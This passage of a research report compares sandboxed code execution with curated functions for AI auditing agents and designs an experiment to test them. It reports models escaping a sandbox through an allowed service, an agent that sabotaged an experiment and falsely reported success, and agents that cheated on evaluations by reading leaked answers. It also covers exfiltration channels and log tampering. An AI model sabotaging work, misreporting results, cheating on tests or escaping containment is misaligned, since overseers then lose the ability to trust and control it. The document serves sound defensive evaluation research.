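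METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, has a strict setting that guards against this. It requires the researcher to name every website the sandbox may reach, and Hawk refuses to run a task that asks for internet access if no sites are named. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* notes that a sandbox can still send data to an allowed site. Hawk can restrict most sites to requests that fetch pages, but the address of a page can also carry information. A model's weights are far too large to send quickly this way, but a password or a private message would fit in one request.

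Passwords and access keys should stay outside the sandbox. In Hawk, a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all the calls to AI models, so the agent's code never holds a key. An auditor's script could still send the target hundreds of questions if researchers gave it a function that passes messages to the trusted program. That program could also count the calls and block any beyond a fixed limit.

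Limits on money and time contain honest mistakes. Inspect lets researchers cap an agent's turns, running time and cost in dollars. An example in its guide to limits allows 15 minutes for a whole task and three minutes for any one command, so one stuck command can't use up all the time. UK AISI explains that the cost limit works only if the software checks it whenever it records a cost. Requests an auditor made with its own key would not count toward the limit.

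Limits can also distort an audit's results. By default, Inspect returns at most 10 megabytes of output from a command. With its built-in sandboxes, it drops the beginning of anything longer and still reports that the command succeeded. If an auditor's program printed 20,000 replies of 1,200 characters each, about 24 megabytes, Inspect would return only about the last 8,000. An average over those would look normal but leave out more than half the data. UK AISI advises writing large outputs to a file instead.

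Logs belong outside the sandbox, where the auditor can't edit them. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank logs by how well they resist tampering. The weakest can be changed without anyone noticing. An append-only log prevents entries from being deleted or reordered. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. Adding a digital signature lets outsiders check the log without trusting the system that produced it. Checking each action before it ran and recording it in a tamper-evident log added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. For 800 requests to a target, that would come to less than seven seconds.

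A log also needs enough detail to show, for example, which prompts a script sent, not only that the script ran. Even an intact log can describe a corrupted experiment. In one run of a simulated experiment that Lynch and colleagues designed, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the work by replacing a data file with one full of zeros. Training finished normally, and Gemini reported success. Catching this in an audit would require a log of which files the program actually loaded.

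Researchers also have to test the sandbox itself. *SandboxEval* (2025) cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. Before testing begins, Anthropic now asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

### What prepared functions can protect

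Sandboxes and curated functions protect against the same risks in different ways:

| At risk | Code in a sandbox | Curated functions |
|---|---|---|
| Outside systems | Network off, or named sites only | No function contacts them |
| Target's weights | Auditor can read its copy but has no route to send it out | Weights stay on another server |
| Private training data | Auditor can read everything copied in | A search returns a few passages at a time |
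| Logs and scores | Stored outside the sandbox | No function changes them |
| Auditor that obeys the target | Can damage anything in the sandbox | Can misuse only the listed functions |

The right-hand column depends on how people write the functions. In Inspect, a custom function runs outside the sandbox, where the sandbox's network setting doesn't apply, unless its author sends the work inside. A carelessly written function that fetches any web address could therefore be more dangerous than arbitrary code in a sealed sandbox.

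Functions have their clearest advantage over open execution in protecting the target's weights. A target with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. An auditor with the file and an open one-gigabit-per-second connection could upload it in about 19 minutes. If the weights are on a separate server, the auditor can send a prompt to a function there and get back replies or a list of active features. Even if a badly written function returned raw weights at 100 kilobytes per call, the auditor would need 1.4 million calls to copy them all. A limit on calls would stop the auditor long before the copy was complete, and would also make it harder to train an imitation of the target on its replies.

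This protection restricts the investigation, since the auditor could change the activations only in ways a developer had prepared. To loosen it, the server could run small programs from the auditor next to the weights, with no network connection, and return only a short result, much as Casper and colleagues proposed. This would keep much of the freedom of open execution, but researchers would have to isolate the server as carefully as any other sandbox.

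Training data is harder to protect, because the auditor may need to quote it as evidence. A private message could appear in the final report whether the auditor uses curated tools or open execution. A curated search tool could remove names and addresses before the auditor sees a passage. If the sandbox holds a full copy of the data, researchers would have to check the report instead.

A well-built sandbox can protect outside systems nearly as well as a fixed list of functions. The OpenAI incident is the main reason for caution, because the models escaped through a service that the sandbox deliberately allowed. A fixed list would have given them far fewer ways to attack that service, but it would also have prevented the test from measuring how well they could exploit software. Few audits need to measure that, and an auditor that needs Python and a connection to the target doesn't need to install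 new software while it runs.

Monitoring provides another chance to catch mistakes under either arrangement. OpenAI had monitors for its models' reasoning but was not running them on the tests involved in the incident. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

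### When a safe environment looks artificial

The main objection to strict containment is that it can make a test less informative. A target that notices its websites and colleagues are invented may behave better than it would in real use, and the auditor will then miss the behaviour it is looking for. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test of hacking ability, because real attackers use the internet.

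An artificial environment can also make a target behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the hacking exercise in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5. In every such run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The result therefore doesn't show how often these models would do the same if they believed real people would suffer. The original incidents give some reason for concern, because Mythos 5 carried on despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet.

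A model's suspicion that it is in a test may also have little effect. In the sabotage scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs, and in four of the eight where it didn't mention an evaluation. These samples are too small to rule out a real difference in either direction.

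Contained tests can still miss misbehaviour if they leave out the conditions in which it occurs. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Nothing in its pre-release audits indicated misbehaviour this severe. But contained tests can include such conditions once somebody thinks of them, and Anthropic has since added them to its standard tests.

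The auditor also doesn't need unrestricted access to test the target in a realistic setting. Researchers can put real software and documents in the target's sealed machine before the audit begins, much as Kissane and colleagues gave a Petri auditor real codebases. The auditor can then study how the target behaves on that material without an internet connection of its own. Live websites and real people are harder to copy. If an audit needs them, it is reasonable to require, as Anthropic's rules for hacking tests suggest, that researchers first establish that they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

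## How to test the two arrangements directly

A direct test would run one auditor on the same targets several times, changing only its tool access. Researchers could build most of this test from existing work. AuditBench includes models that have planted behaviours and a way to score audits, and the coding experiment by Yang, Yu and Desell shows how to change an agent's tools while keeping its model and instructions the same.

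### Four arms

The experiment needs four arms, or groups of runs that differ only in what the auditor can do:

| Arm | How the auditor acts | Prompts it may send to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Curated calls | Requests functions from a fixed list | Up to 5,000 |
| Programmatic calling | Writes code that can only call the same functions | Up to 5,000 |
| Open execution | Runs any program in a sandbox | Up to 5,000 |
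| Capped open execution | Runs any program in a sandbox | As many as curated auditors typically send |

Developers should make the curated list as good as they can. Otherwise, open execution might do better only because the curated functions were poor. The list should include the scaffolded tools that did best in AuditBench. These tools can send the target 100 prompts in one call. Auditors with open execution should get the same functions as a code library.

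Comparing curated calls with programmatic calling shows whether writing code helps when the operations stay the same. Comparing programmatic calling with open execution shows whether it helps to go beyond the prepared functions, for example by running software that the target wrote.

All four arms should use the same auditor model, targets and token budget, and the same instructions apart from the description of the tools. The budget should include text written by helper models, which AuditBench didn't count. Every auditor must also have access to the same evidence, because Slater and colleagues found that extra material can greatly change an audit's results. The simplest choice is to show every auditor only the target's replies.

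The capped arm is necessary because auditors with the same limit may send very different numbers of prompts. With a limit of 5,000, a curated auditor might stop after 300 while an auditor running a script sends all 5,000. If the second auditor found more, researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was its freedom to write code or the extra prompts. They could run a small pilot to see how many prompts curated auditors send, then have the target's server enforce that number in the capped arm.

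### What to measure

The main outcome is the detection rate. Each auditor should name one behaviour or report that it found nothing, instead of making ten guesses as in AuditBench. The judge model should receive only that short statement, to hide which arm produced it.

Some targets should be clean, with no planted behaviour. Researchers should still train these models on a similar amount of harmless material, or auditors might recognise them by the lack of extra training. Suppose half the targets are clean, and curated auditors detect 35% of the planted behaviours and falsely accuse 5% of the clean models, while auditors with open execution detect 45% and falsely accuse 30%. If neither group makes any other false accusations, 88% of the curated auditors' accusations would be correct, compared with 60% for auditors with open execution.

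Even a model with no planted behaviour has faults. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks their base model already had, and they warn that auditors may report those instead of the planted behaviour. Researchers should therefore test each reported fault on new prompts and count real but unplanted faults separately.

Behaviours that only one arm finds are also important, since a developer could use both kinds of auditor. But some behaviours will be found by only one arm by chance. If each arm has a 10% chance of finding a behaviour in any given run, and each has 16 runs, there is about a 30% chance that exactly one arm finds it. To measure how often this happens, researchers could run the same arm twice and count the behaviours that only one copy finds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, which compares two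 samples from the same model.

Agreement between repeat runs is harder to interpret. Suppose two auditors each detect half of the behaviours on average. One finds the same half every time, while the other has a 50% chance of finding each behaviour on any run. Repeating the audit would reveal more behaviours only with the second auditor. High agreement makes a single audit's results more repeatable, but it can also mean that the auditor misses the same behaviours every time.

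Researchers should record all the resources each audit uses, including computing time and human checking. They should also count the agent's attempts to exceed its permissions, such as trying to open a blocked website, whether or not the attempts succeed. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested attempted to cheat in some of the cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Researchers should therefore count attempts from the logs rather than relying on the models' own accounts, and treat the count as a minimum because a monitor will miss some.

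### Behaviours the tool designers don't know about

People who know which behaviours were planted may unintentionally write functions suited to detecting them. Sheshadri and colleagues used six of their 14 behaviours to develop their tools, and Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw their fixed program had to find. Developers auditing a new model don't have this knowledge.

One team should therefore finish the functions before another team chooses the behaviours. The second team shouldn't see the functions, or it might pick behaviours they are especially good or bad at finding. Independent reviewers could then sort the behaviours by whether the functions were designed to find them.

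If supporters of open execution are right, its advantage should be larger on the unforeseen behaviours. If half the targets have unforeseen behaviours and half have foreseen ones, detecting a 10-point difference in that advantage between the two halves takes about four times as many targets as detecting a 10-point advantage overall.

New behaviours also prevent guessing. AuditBench's 14 behaviours are public, so an auditor that had memorised them could name ten without investigating and include the correct one about 71% of the time. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies, recommends keeping test questions or answers private. It does not cover agent evaluations but says many of its practices apply to them. Researchers can also check for guessing by asking the auditor for an answer without giving it access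 to the target. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that diagnose software faults, includes closed-book checks like this.

### Keeping the answer out of reach

An auditor that can run programs can also search files, which may reveal the behaviour it is meant to find. Sheshadri and colleagues made their targets by training adapters, small sets of extra weights, for an ordinary model. If an adapter's folder or configuration file names the behaviour, the auditor can identify it just by listing the files.

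Agents do find such clues. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched past test logs and realised that agents had found the answer to a hacking challenge in a configuration file. In DistDebug-Bench, folder names revealed the number of the original bug report, and the project's history still contained the later fix. A leakage check flagged 28.3% of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts, but only 1.1% after the researchers removed the later history.

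Leaks of this kind would favour open execution, because curated auditors can't read the files. Suppose both arms have a true detection rate of 35%, but a share $l$ of the open-execution runs finds the answer in a file. The measured rate in that arm becomes

$$0.35+0.65\,l$$

If $l$ were 28.3%, the rate would be about 53%, an 18-point advantage that did not come from better auditing. If $l$ were 1.1%, this advantage would be less than one point.

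The best protection is to keep the target on another server under a neutral name, so that the sandbox contains no adapter or configuration file. If auditors need the weights, researchers should merge each adapter into the base model and give all targets, including clean ones, files with the same names, sizes and dates. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), an agent looking for security flaws guessed that someone had added certain files to the code, based on their names and sizes.

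The sandbox should also have no internet access. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 copied the official fix from a project's public repository instead of working it out. According to *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline and recommends stating the rules clearly and reviewing transcripts for cheating.

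Before each run, a program should search everything the auditor can see for words that reveal the behaviour, much as Yang, Yu and Desell stop a run if they find an answer file. People have to check the hits, because these searches raise many false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reports 348 hits across seven tasks, none of which was a real leak.

Researchers can test for remaining leaks by repeating some audits in a more thoroughly cleaned sandbox. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) makes this comparison for a coding benchmark. If the success rate falls by more than chance would explain, the original environment was probably leaking answers.

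### How many runs and targets

Suppose curated auditors detect 35% of planted behaviours, and researchers want to know whether open execution raises this to 45%. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. They also accept a 5% chance of one if there is no difference. If every run is independent, the number needed in each arm is

$$m=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{0.35\times0.65+0.45\times0.55}{(0.45-0.35)^2}\approx 373$$

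AuditBench has 16 runs on each of 56 targets, or 896 for each set of tools, which looks like more than enough. But runs on the same target are not independent, since an easy target tends to be easy every time. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction from medical research, which multiplies the number of runs by a design effect:

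$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs on each target and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect with 16 runs is 5.5, so the 896 runs provide about as much information as 163 independent runs. That is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 15 points. To detect a 10-point difference, researchers would need about 129 targets.

The assumed value of 0.3 may be too low. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 for agents on GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use questions. At a correlation of 0.6, the experiment would need about 233 targets.

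More repeats are a poor substitute for more targets. With $\rho$ at 0.3, each arm would need:

| Runs per target | Targets needed | Total runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 | 373 |
| 4 | 178 | 712 |
| 16 | 129 | 2,064 |
| 64 | 116 | 7,424 |

Even with unlimited repeats, researchers would need 112 targets, because repeats make the detection rate more precise only for the targets already in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". A developer choosing tools to audit a new model needs a measure of generalized accuracy.

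The new targets should also have new behaviours. AuditBench's 56 targets cover only 14 behaviours, with four versions of each. If the results of all 64 runs on the same behaviour had a correlation of 0.3, the 896 runs would give only about as much information as 45 independent runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions can make the standard error more than three times as large.

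Researchers can reduce the number of targets by running every arm on the same ones. They can then subtract one arm's detection rate from another's on each target, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. If runs on the same target but in different arms have a correlation of $\eta$, the design effect falls to

$$1+(n-1)\rho-n\eta$$

With 16 runs per target and $\rho$ at 0.3, the number of targets depends heavily on $\eta$:

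| Correlation between arms ($\eta$) | Targets needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 129 |
| 0.1 | 91 |
| 0.2 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 17 |

Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* that this kind of design has no advantage when $\eta$ is zero. It helps most when the same targets are hard in every arm. But tools can change which targets are hard, as the Petri material did in AuditBench, so $\eta$ may be lower than $\rho$. Researchers should estimate both in a pilot.

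If $\eta$ is 0.2, an experiment with 54 targets and 16 runs per target in each of four arms would take 3,456 runs. With four runs per target in each arm, it would need 103 targets but 1,648 runs. The second design would be cheaper if an audit costs a lot compared with training a target. Both designs need far more behaviours than the 14 in AuditBench.

These figures are for one comparison between two arms. If researchers make three comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive could be about 14%. A stricter threshold that keeps the overall chance at 5% would require about a third more targets.

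### Which results would favour each side

Researchers should write down how they will interpret the results before they run the experiment. These patterns would be the most informative:

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Open execution detects more than curated calls even with the cap, and makes no more false accusations | Open code execution |
| Open execution loses its advantage under the cap | Letting auditors send more prompts, by whatever means |
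| Programmatic calling matches open execution, and both beat curated calls | Programmatic tool calling |
| Curated calls detect at least as many unforeseen behaviours, with fewer false accusations | Curated function calls |

If curated tools did better only on behaviours that their designers had foreseen, the result would show the value of the designers' knowledge but would not rebut the main argument for open execution. If each arrangement reliably found behaviours that the other missed, developers would have good reason to use both. Frequent attempts by agents to exceed their permissions would count against open execution, especially if the sandbox failed to stop them.

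One arrangement could be better than the other even if the experiment finds no statistically significant difference. An experiment just large enough to detect a 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so one arrangement could be 5 points better even if the measured difference were zero. Researchers should decide in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then check whether the measured difference, plus or minus the margin of error, stays within that limit.

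The answer may also depend on the auditor model. Greenblatt suggests that stronger agents have less need for prepared tools. If so, curated calls should become less useful relative to open code execution as auditors improve. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a weaker and a stronger auditor on the same targets.
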